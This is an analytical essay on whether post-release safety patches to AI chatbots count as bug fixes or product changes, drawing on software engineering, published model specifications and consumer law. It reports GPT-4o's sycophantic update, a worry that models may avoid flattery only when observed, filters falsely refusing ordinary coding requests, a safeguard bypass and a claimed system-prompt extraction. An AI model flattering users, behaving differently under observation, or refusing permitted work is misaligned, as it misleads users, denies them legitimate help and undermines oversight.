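# Is a safety patch to a deployed AI model a bug fix or a new product?

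## How a model is changed after release

A safety patch is a change that an AI company makes to a released model, or to the system around it, to reduce harm. The patch may add refusals, alter how a chatbot talks to people, or restrict what an AI agent can do on a user's behalf. When it arrives, customers have often been paying for the product for months, and some have built work around the old behaviour. The patch may repair a fault, change a service that customers have already bought, or replace it with a different product, and the company owes customers different things in each case. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what a company can change, and how.

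Suppose a programmer subscribes to Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. On June 11, 2026, she asks Claude Fable 5, a model released two days earlier, to debug a program, and it does. On July 2, she sends a similar request, but a filter blocks it. She sees a notice about the block, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model came back on July 1 with a new classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block them. The classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic mentions no change to Fable 5 itself.

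A subscriber who uses Fable 5 does not get a copy of it. The model consists of weights, billions of numbers set by training, which stay on computers the provider controls. The subscriber pays to send a limited number of requests to whatever system the provider is running behind the chat window that day. Even the model name chosen in the menu may not determine which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that customers of its chatbot who had chosen "Latest" were moved to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, while those who had explicitly chosen the older GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. A customer who reaches the limit on a model's longer thinking may get answers from another model.

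### One request, layer by layer

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) divide what a provider can change into three layers. The model layer contains the weights. The system layer around it contains the router, the standing instructions, the filters and the tools. At the surface layer, the chat app can differ from the API, which developers' programs use to send requests. The order in which a request passes through these parts varies between companies, and some filters check the answer as well as the request.

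Routing means sending a request to one of several models without the user choosing which. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's router was sending the parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed acute distress to slower reasoning models. On October 3, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company began sending them to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it had by then trained for such conversations. On the paid Plus and Pro plans, Instant no longer moves to a higher thinking level automatically for hard questions, but OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety. A routing change doesn't alter any model, so undoing one should take little more than restoring the old rule.

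The chosen model then receives a system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before the user's message. OpenAI used one in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Providers can edit a system prompt quickly, but the effects are harder to predict. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic describes an instruction it added to Claude Code, its coding agent, on April 16, 2026. The instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

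Classifiers take longer to change well. Anthropic runs them on every request to Fable 5 and usually sends flagged requests to a weaker model, with a notice to the user. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its biology classifier flagged almost every biology question. Over several weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's rules, took comments from experts, produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Reinstating an older classifier would presumably be much faster, but it would again let through whatever that version missed.

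Anthropic sets its filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The filter may therefore have worked as intended when it blocked the programmer's request, which makes it harder to call the block a malfunction.

Changing the weights means more training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process in unusual detail. The company takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and first trains it on examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, the company scores the answers with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Separate signals may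 cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the relative importance given to each affects how the model behaves. OpenAI usually develops many small adjustments separately, combines them into one candidate model, and tests it with benchmark questions, expert testers and a small share of users before release.

This way of working makes the effects of a patch to the weights hard to confine. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning, the general name for such further training, typically shifts all of a model's weights, and that training in one subject can alter answers in others. The practical way to undo a patch is to restore the previous version, which also removes the good changes. OpenAI did this with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday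 night to reduce the worst effects, then began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Tool permissions matter once a model works as an agent that runs code, operates a browser or sends messages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September 29, 2026 introduce "dots", always-on agents whose owners connect the apps and set what the agents may do alone. Since October 30, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, developers who build on the company's agent service can replace an agent's list of tools during a session, either to remove a tool or to put it back. For some tools, the new list applies from the model's next step. Developers can also have a model approve or deny an agent's requests for permission. With GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, OpenAI added monitoring that checks for misaligned behaviour while the agent works and can stop a conversation for review.

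### Which changes count as safety patches

New refusals, the kind of change the programmer encountered, can come from the model's training as well as from a filter. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 combines protections trained into the model with real-time checks, and acknowledges that these can affect legitimate requests. A refusal looks much the same to the user either way, but its source largely determines how fast the company could reverse it.

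A personality change is a safety patch when the company alters the model's tone or manner to prevent harm. In the October 2025 update, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services. Later that month it revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to discourage language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Many personality updates have nothing to do with safety. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI retuned GPT-5.3 Instant to stop it ending answers with teasers.

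Tighter permissions limit the actions an agent can take without changing how it converses. An agent that used to send emails by itself might have to ask first, or might lose access to the mailbox. GPT-6 Astra was monitored from the day of its release, so the monitoring was part of what its buyers bought. Adding the same monitoring to an agent that a business already uses would be a patch.

Retirement withdraws a model from a service without patching it, though customers often experience it as the harshest change. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 but kept it available in the API. When it retired the GPT-5.1 models a month later, existing conversations continued on newer ones. Notice periods vary widely. ChatGPT subscribers got 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, while developers using some older image models had six months, from June 2 to December 1, 2026, according to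 OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

Providers also change models to save time or money. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run, possibly with some loss of quality. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, which sets how long the model works before it answers. Long thinking had made the program look frozen and used up tokens, the chunks of text in which providers measure usage. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, after users complained that the product seemed less intelligent. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's standard thinking time, saying that users preferred faster replies. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4. Shorter thinking also costs a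 provider less, so the stated reason may not be the only one.

One update can serve several purposes. The new route for conversations about distress was meant to make responses both helpful and quicker. OpenAI's May 28, 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant improved the model's style and also removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code. In June 2025 OpenAI released a new version of o4-mini to adjust the length of its answers, then withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The withdrawal was a safety patch to a style update, but a customer who missed the announcement would have seen only that the answers changed twice.

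### Subscribers, developers and owners of weights

How much of this reaches a customer depends on whether they bought access to a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model currently in ChatGPT, and the company changed what it points to on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. OpenAI's *chat-latest* lists only the alias as a version, so a developer who prefers the August behaviour cannot keep using it. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

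A model's name alone is not enough to tell whether it is an alias or a snapshot. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming system between the two, as its *Model IDs and versioning* explains.

Chatbot subscribers are the most exposed to these changes. Every layer can change, and none of the seven companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. The default model can also be replaced outright, as when OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's paying customers to GPT-6 on October 7, 2026.

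A developer can pin a snapshot by requesting it by its exact name. Anthropic promises that the weights behind that name will not change, but says that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's probabilities, still can. Pinning therefore protects a developer from a personality trained into a newer version, but offers little protection from a new safety classifier.

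The available measurements are consistent with this picture but incomplete. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular company. They recorded the probabilities returned for the first token of the answer and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. But the letter "x" is unlikely to trigger a safety filter, so finding no change on an endpoint is only weak evidence that no new refusals were added. The method also cannot distinguish a retrained model from new hardware.

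Of those 37 changes, 34 were to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The endpoints belonged to hosting companies that run the models for a fee and can alter their own copies and settings, so these models can change even though customers might expect them to be the most stable. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius, about suspected changes, both declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

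When people download a model's weights and run them on their own machines, the developer cannot change those copies. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and it cannot add a refusal to a copy that somebody else holds. Users can keep the behaviour they chose for as long as they like, but the model's faults also remain unless they install a corrected version or retrain it themselves.

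## What makes a model's behaviour a bug

People need a standard to call something a fault. In software that standard is the specification, a statement of how a product should behave, and a bug is a departure from it. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) gives the example of a programmer who sets out to multiply two numbers but writes a program that adds them. Entering 2 and 3 exposes the bug because the program returns 5 instead of 6, but entering 2 and 2 doesn't, because adding and multiplying both give 4.

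A trained model has no simple specification behind it. How warmly ChatGPT greets a new business idea, for example, is a result of its training rather than of a line of code someone wrote. To decide whether a patch fixes a bug, we therefore first need something that can serve as the specification. The plausible candidates are what the maker intended, what the maker published about how the model should behave, and what users have come to rely on.

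For many faults the choice makes no difference, but it matters for the programmer whose debugging request Fable 5's new classifier blocked. The block was consistent with Anthropic's intention because of the company's safety margin, but it kept her from getting help the model had given her in June.

### Can software malfunction?

Floridi and his co-authors doubt that software can malfunction in the way a car or a camera can. They separate two kinds of malfunction. An object dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect from things of its type, like a cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. It misfunctions when it does its job but also has a harmful side effect that a comparable object would not. One of their examples is a film camera that took good pictures but could overheat and burn the person holding it.

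Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because every copy contains the same instructions. If one copy fails where another works, the fault is in the hardware. If all of them fail, the design is wrong. When a program adds instead of multiplying, it adds correctly, and the programmer made the mistake. In 2008 a patch for the online game EVE Online used a file with the same name as one that the operating system needs to start, and several thousand computers would not boot. Every copy of the patch had this flaw. Floridi and colleagues allow only that a whole type of software can misfunction, in a loose sense, when it has a side effect that comparable software for the same job could avoid.

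According to *Can't Software Malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025), this argument assumes that engineers completely control a machine through the software they write, and that software is a self-contained unit. The paper rejects both assumptions because programs have become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and running one now involves many people besides the engineers. Software can therefore perform badly even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error.

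Few kinds of software fit those two assumptions as poorly as a chatbot. Its developers do not write the weights, and its answers also depend on a router, a system prompt and filters that other teams may change at any time. So the objection seems right about AI products. But the older argument still has a useful consequence for customers. Subscribers to a hosted model generally share the same weights, so a dissatisfied subscriber can't exchange a defective copy for a good one. If the model behaves badly for everybody, the remedy has to come from the company that trained it and set up the system around it.

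Asking whether a side effect is avoidable also helps decide whether a false refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, is a bug. Floridi and his co-authors use this test to explain why an oven that scorches the kitchen floor is faulty but a petrol car that pollutes is not. The scorching is avoidable because other ovens don't do it, but burning petrol always pollutes. A side effect counts as avoidable only if there is a comparably useful alternative available without extraordinary effort. They add that the judgement about petrol cars could change as cleaner cars become cheaper.

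Anthropic expected false alarms from Fable 5's filters, but that does not make them unavoidable. In Anthropic's own tests, the retrained biology classifier avoided most of the earlier switches to a weaker model and still caught dangerous requests, so by this standard those switches look like a misfunction. The programmer's case is less clear. Whether her blocked request counts as a misfunction depends on whether anyone can build a classifier that stops the Amazon researchers' technique and lets ordinary debugging through. A side effect that is acceptable now could count as a misfunction next year if a better classifier is built.

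### Repairs, improvements and mislabelled bugs

Software engineers have long sorted changes to a finished program by purpose. Corrective maintenance repairs a fault. Adaptive maintenance adjusts the program to outside changes, such as a new operating system or law. Perfective maintenance improves something that already works, and preventive maintenance removes a weakness before it causes trouble.

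Some updates to AI models fit a single category. When OpenAI restored the "Extended" thinking time that it had shortened by mistake, the change was corrective. The system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational was perfective. Fable 5's July classifier is harder to place. It was corrective because the existing safeguards had let through a technique they should have stopped, preventive because it guarded against later use of that technique, and partly adaptive because the US government had put export controls on the model. None of these labels describes what happened to the programmer, because they classify changes by the maker's reasons. An entirely corrective change can still take something away from a customer.

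Even the people who maintain a program often mislabel its issue reports. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) checked 7,401 reports that developers had marked as fixed, from five open-source Java projects run by Apache and Mozilla. Herzig read each report and its comments, and looked at the code change if the problem was still unclear. The 3,093 reports that seemed mislabelled then went to Just, who reviewed them without knowing Herzig's new labels. The two resolved their 340 disagreements together, and the whole process took 725 hours.

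They found that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs were about something else. Developers had closed 9% of the supposed bugs by improving a feature that already worked, 5.1% by correcting the documentation and 3.9% by adding a new feature. The rest involved jobs such as tidying code or changing tests. The reverse error was less common, as fewer than 3% of the reports filed as requests for features or improvements were bugs. Across all types of report, 42.6% had the wrong label.

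Herzig and colleagues suspect that reports are mislabelled as bugs mainly because users and developers see problems differently. "Users tend to consider every problem as a bug", they write, and the user picks the label when filing a report. "Bug" is the default label in many tracking systems, and developers rarely correct it once they have dealt with the problem. Developers also disagree among themselves.

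The exact rate depends on the rules the researchers chose. They counted a change as an improvement if it brought an existing feature into line with its specification, which would be a bug fix under the definition at the start of this section. They acknowledge that other rules would give other results, and a rate from five open-source projects cannot be applied to complaints about chatbots. Still, two specialists with the code, the documentation and the developers' discussions needed written rules and a second reading to agree, and a ChatGPT subscriber has much less to go on. In a chatbot's release notes, the company decides whether to call something a fix. It has an obvious reason to prefer that word to "change", so its label is weak evidence of which one happened.

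### Three places to look for the specification

In ordinary engineering, the maker's intention sets the specification. Floridi and his co-authors trace malfunction to the gap between the function a designer intended and the purpose a user sees in the product. Intention covers situations that nobody wrote down, but outsiders can't inspect it, and a company can describe it after the event in whatever way suits the outcome. Large organisations also want several things at once. A team may want a chatbot to be enjoyable to use and to tell people unwelcome truths, but reward the first quality more effectively than the second.

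A published document at least lets outsiders check what the company said. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

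Some of the Spec concerns OpenAI's own conduct. *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. It also says that the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. These passages are closer to promises than to descriptions of the model's behaviour. A patch that broke one of them would be a failure by the company even if the model did exactly what its developers wanted.

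Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces it as a detailed description of the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, with the reasons behind them, and explains that Anthropic uses it in training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compares the two approaches in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and says Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. The October revision, if anything, widened the contrast.

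That difference affects how easily anyone can find a bug. A model that does something a rule forbids has clearly broken the rule, but if a document describes a thoughtful and honest character, two careful readers may disagree over whether a curt refusal was out of character. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write such documents, although leading developers around the world have begun to publish them.

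OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic says Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution. This makes the documents unusual as specifications, but they are still useful, since most software ships with known bugs. Because a model will nearly always conform only partly, a better test of a patch is whether it brought the model's behaviour closer to the document or moved it further away. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a set of difficult prompts that the company assembled to test how well its models follow each principle. Anyone who has those prompts could run them before and after a patch and compare the results.

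Users, meanwhile, come to depend on undocumented behaviour. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, who noticed it while migrating the underlying infrastructure of a very large software system. Once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the contract promises. In *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, Feathers extends the idea beyond programming interfaces. When a change breaks something people were using, their complaints can force the maker to preserve behaviour it never wanted to keep.

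Suppose a developer's program detects refusals by looking for the words "I can't help with that". If the provider retrains the model to decline more politely, the program stops working, even though the provider hasn't departed from any document and has arguably improved the model. With hundreds of millions of users, almost any update will cause problems like this, including one that repairs an obvious fault, because somebody will have relied on the fault.

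Users' reliance on a behaviour makes a poor specification, because if everything they depend on were part of the standard, every patch would introduce a bug and the word "bug" would stop being useful. Reliance is much better evidence of whether a product changed, and for whom. The published document is the strongest of the three candidates for deciding what was a fault, and the maker's intention helps where the document is unclear. Some reliance deserves more weight because the company invited it, for instance by advertising a model for coding, but that extra weight depends on what the company promised its buyers.

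### If the company can rewrite the document

One objection to using the published document as the standard is that the company that trains the model also writes the document, so it could change both and call the result a bug fix. The study by Herzig and his colleagues includes a small-scale example. In one report, a user of Tomcat, a web server program, complained that the server ignored one of his settings. The maintainers corrected the spelling of the setting in the manual and closed the complaint without changing the software.

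That was reasonable, since the manual was wrong. A behaviour document is different, because users cannot independently tell whether the model or the document was mistaken. A company can also change several parts of the document at once, as OpenAI did in its October 2026 revision. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had removed sections asking its models to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI called this retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. OpenAI also moved a rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which only OpenAI controls, to a level that users can explicitly override.

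If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to show less curiosity about its users' projects, the change would have moved the model away from the Model Spec in September 2026 but been neutral in November. Users would have noticed the same difference in either month. Measurements have a similar problem. When OpenAI reported that newer models followed an earlier version of the Spec better than older models had, it acknowledged that some of the improvement might come from changes in its policies.

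The natural reply is that changes should be judged against the version in force at purchase. A company could still change its model in any way the law allows, but it could not call a change a repair by citing a rule it wrote after the sale. This is practical for OpenAI's customers because the October announcement links to a version of the Spec with a fixed date, so someone who subscribed that week can find out what the company was aiming for.

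The meaning of "at purchase" is less obvious for a subscription. A customer who joined in September 2026 and renewed in November has paid under two versions. If the first payment counts, two people using the same model on the same day may be entitled to different behaviour. If every renewal counts, the company can change what customers are entitled to just by publishing a revision and waiting a month. The last renewal before the patch seems a fair compromise, provided that the company drew attention to the revision early enough for customers to leave. A revision published on the same day as the patch should not count.

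Vagueness is the more serious problem, and dating the document does not solve it. The company can present nearly any new refusal as harm minimisation and its later removal as faithfulness to human intent, without changing the document. Worked examples in the document could limit this freedom, but Mowshowitz criticises many of the new ones because their answers are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance in hard cases. The reply therefore works well where a document is specific, but where it only names conflicting values, even an old version leaves the company free to interpret it.

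### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A passage in the company's Model Spec already discouraged this, so OpenAI did not need to rewrite that passage.

The update was part of a series, as OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year of its launch. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. It combined several candidate improvements, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. Each improvement had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed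 it separately, but the company later concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's benchmark tests generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people on the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

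The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users soon posted many examples on social media. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) recounts asking ChatGPT for comments on an outline and receiving words such as "amazing" and "a game-changer". More seriously, by OpenAI's own account, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health and their emotional dependence on the chatbot.

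By Sunday OpenAI had begun to undo the update. It edited the system prompt first and then restored the old model. OpenAI did not publish the edit in its account, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt from before and after the change. In his version, the earlier prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the later one told it to be warm but honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

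OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information about the change. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, to explain their known limitations, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. In a blog post on May 2, 2025, the developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

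The sycophancy was a bug by almost any standard. OpenAI did not intend it, and the Spec had a section against it, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman the day before the rollback. That section was in force before the update, so OpenAI did not invent the rule to justify its repair. Floridi and his co-authors would presumably call the sycophancy a misfunction caused by a design error, because ChatGPT still answered questions but with a harmful side effect that the previous version had shown to be at least partly avoidable. Like the program that adds, the model did what its makers had built it to do, even though they had not intended the result.

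A behaviour can be a bug even if users like it at first. People who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it, but those tests captured immediate reactions. OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Someone may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant and still want a chatbot that would have pointed out the plan's flaws.

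The product changed with the update. OpenAI set out to alter ChatGPT's default personality, altered it more than it intended, and did not properly tell the service's 500 million weekly users. The faulty behaviour made the change a bad one, but even if the new personality had been delightful, subscribers would have been using a noticeably different product from Wednesday's.

The rollback also changed what users saw, and anyone who had enjoyed the flattery lost it. But it is better described as restoring the product they had bought. The new version had lasted less than a week, so few people could have built much around it. After a year of use, the same rollback would have been much more disruptive, even if the same passage in the Spec justified it. Users have more to lose the longer they use a model, as OpenAI later found when it retired GPT-4o itself.

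The rollback also did not restore exactly the earlier product. If Pliny's account of the prompt is accurate, users now had the old weights with a new instruction against flattery. OpenAI described the old weights' behaviour only as "more balanced" and said it was still testing new fixes. Adler doubted that such fixes would be simple, because training a model not to flatter may teach it to avoid flattery only when somebody would notice. The rollback returned ChatGPT to roughly its April 23 behaviour, which was closer to the Spec than the update's but did not necessarily comply with it.

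OpenAI could go back to a recent version that most people were content with, but for many safety patches no comparable version exists. No earlier Fable 5 had both blocked the Amazon researchers' technique and helped the programmer debug her code, so comparing versions cannot settle whether Anthropic repaired the product to her detriment. That depends on what she was entitled to expect when she paid for it.

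## What the buyer was promised

Companies make promises in their advertisements, free trials and published documents as well as in their contracts, and the law imposes others. How many of these promises a customer can rely on depends heavily on where she lives and why she bought the product.

Fable 5's new classifier blocked the programmer's debugging request. She would have the strongest legal case if she lived in the European Union and wrote code as a hobby. EU law protects consumers, whom it defines as people acting outside their trade, business or profession. If she was debugging for her employer, she would lose most of that protection.

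### Conformity in EU law

The main rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), which member states have applied through their own laws since January 2022. The directive covers digital services that people pay for with money and many that they pay for with personal data, so it can also protect users of a free chatbot. Its central requirement is that a product conform to both the contract and what a consumer may reasonably expect. Google's *Privacy & Terms* defines a lack of conformity as the difference between how something should work and how it does work. This is close to an engineer's definition of a bug, but the law supplies part of the specification.

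Article 7 requires the service to match the description, quality, functions and updates set out in the contract. The service must also suit any particular purpose that the customer mentioned before buying and the company accepted. Chatbot subscribers rarely get to mention one, because they click through a sign-up page without negotiating. Article 7 therefore entitles them only to what the order page spells out.

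Article 8 gives consumers more, because it applies whatever the contract contains. The service must be fit for the purposes for which people normally use services of its type, which for a model like Fable 5 clearly include debugging. It must also have the qualities and performance that are normal for its type and that a consumer may reasonably expect. The examples listed include functionality, accessibility, continuity and security, but not safety. The list is open-ended, though, and a consumer may reasonably expect a chatbot not to encourage self-harm.

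A company's public statements, especially its advertising, affect what a consumer may reasonably expect. The company is not bound by a statement if it shows that it could not have known about it, that it corrected it in a comparable way before the sale, or that the statement could not have influenced the decision to buy. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution presumably count as public statements. Few subscribers read them before paying, but the company would have to show that they could not have affected the purchase, which is harder than showing that few people read them. Because of the exception for corrections, a company can lower what future customers may expect by revising a document, but the revision does not change what existing customers were told when they signed up.

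The service must also match any trial version or preview offered before the sale. Someone who spends a week with a free chatbot, likes its frankness and then subscribes could argue that the free version set the standard. The company would probably reply that its free plan is a separate product, not a trial. The directive doesn't define "trial version" or "preview".

The company must also supply the updates needed to keep the service in conformity, including security updates, and tell consumers about them. With a subscription, this duty lasts as long as the contract, and the service must conform throughout. So a company can owe its customers a safety patch, and can also breach its duty by supplying one that makes the service worse.

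If a subscriber complains, the company has to prove that the service conformed, which helps people who cannot inspect the weights or filters. If it cannot, the consumer is normally entitled to a free repair within a reasonable time. If the repair fails or never comes, she can ask for part of her money back or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract.

The refund would usually be small, so for most subscribers the right to a repair is worth more. Suppose a subscription costs €20 a month, and a fault halves its value for five days of a thirty-day month, roughly as long as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use. The refund would be 20 × 5/30 × 1/2, or about €1.67.

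### Sky Österreich and services that keep changing

On July 9, 2026, the EU's highest court ruled on another subscriber right, the right to change one's mind within 14 days of buying something online. The case concerned Sky Österreich, an Austrian television company that required streaming customers to accept that the service would start immediately and that they would lose this right. The ruling interprets the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, not the directive on conformity. The 2011 directive lets sellers exclude the right for "digital content" but not for a "digital service".

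According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Streaming subscriptions* (2026), a streaming subscription is a digital service if the offering is dynamic and goes beyond the stable provision of specific content. Recommendations that adapt to what a customer watches are one sign of this. Sky's subscriptions appeared to qualify, although the Austrian Supreme Court still has to verify the facts. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, adds that the rules for services apply when a contract's category is in doubt.

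A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and composes a new answer to each question fits this description at least as well as a streaming service. Its subscribers therefore probably have 14 days to try it and cancel, as OpenAI's and Google's European terms already allow. The provider can charge for use in that period if the customer asked it to start the service within those 14 days. The Court allowed the charge to reflect the value of what the customer watched as well as the time elapsed, so a heavy chatbot user might owe more than half a month's fee for two weeks.

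The ruling has less direct effect on conformity, because Articles 7 and 8 apply to both digital content and digital services. But it may influence arguments about what subscribers can expect. If a chatbot is a service partly because it keeps changing, a company can argue that no buyer could reasonably expect it to stay the same. That seems right about change in general, but it doesn't justify every change. A customer with Sky's sport package has to accept that the schedule will vary, but could still complain if the sport disappeared.

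### British and American warranties

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for any purpose the customer made known, and as described. Quality is satisfactory if a reasonable person would think so, and the Act lists safety among the factors to consider. If the contract lets the seller modify the content, the modified version must meet the same standards. The seller may improve or add features as long as the content still matches its description. The seller cannot use the contract to exclude the buyer's rights under these rules.

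It is less clear whether the Act treats a hosted chatbot as digital content or as a service. If it is a service, the company has to use reasonable care and skill, so a company that had trained and tested its model carefully might meet the standard even if the model turned out to be harmful. The classification therefore matters more in Britain than in the EU, where the conformity rules are the same for both. Even for digital content, the test may be hard to apply. The law firm Shoosmiths asked in 2024 how consumers could assess the quality and fitness of a product that is "constantly learning and evolving".

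In American sales law, a warranty is a promise about a product, either stated by the seller or implied by law. The rules are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state except Louisiana has adopted for sales of goods. A seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact, making a promise, describing the goods or showing a sample, if this becomes part of the basis of the bargain. Opinions and ordinary sales talk don't count. The implied warranty of merchantability requires the goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes, and another implied warranty covers a special purpose for which the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement.

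Sellers can disclaim the implied warranties with conspicuous wording or a phrase such as "as is". Express warranties are harder to disclaim, because a disclaimer has no effect if it cannot reasonably be reconciled with what the seller promised.

All of this depends on the product being a good, which the Code defines mainly as something movable. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court decided that software could be one. The court compared a program with music, which becomes a good when somebody puts it on a compact disc. But a ChatGPT subscriber receives neither a disc nor a copy of the model. OpenAI could therefore argue that it sells access to a service and that Article 2 doesn't apply. A subscriber could reply that the same program would have come in a box thirty years ago, and that people need no less protection because it now runs on a remote computer.

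The subscriber's argument is a good reason to change the law, but the company's argument fits the existing wording better. When a contract combines goods and services, courts usually ask which is the main part, and a chatbot subscription may contain no goods. People who download a model's weights do get a copy, but usually without paying for it.

Even if a court applied Article 2, its warranties mostly concern the condition of the goods on delivery. This works for a toaster, but a subscriber may complain that a service was fine in June and worse in July. Unless the seller explicitly promised future performance, American warranty law has nothing like the EU duty to keep a service in conformity.

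### What the companies put in writing

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply in the United States and most other countries, offer ChatGPT "as is" and disclaim warranties of merchantability, fitness for a particular purpose and satisfactory quality. OpenAI limits its liability to a customer to $100 or the previous 12 months' payments, whichever is greater. It promises customers 30 days' notice before changing the terms in ways that seriously disadvantage them, but makes no such promise about changes to ChatGPT itself. It describes the terms as the entire agreement, which would make it harder for a customer to rely on an advertisement.

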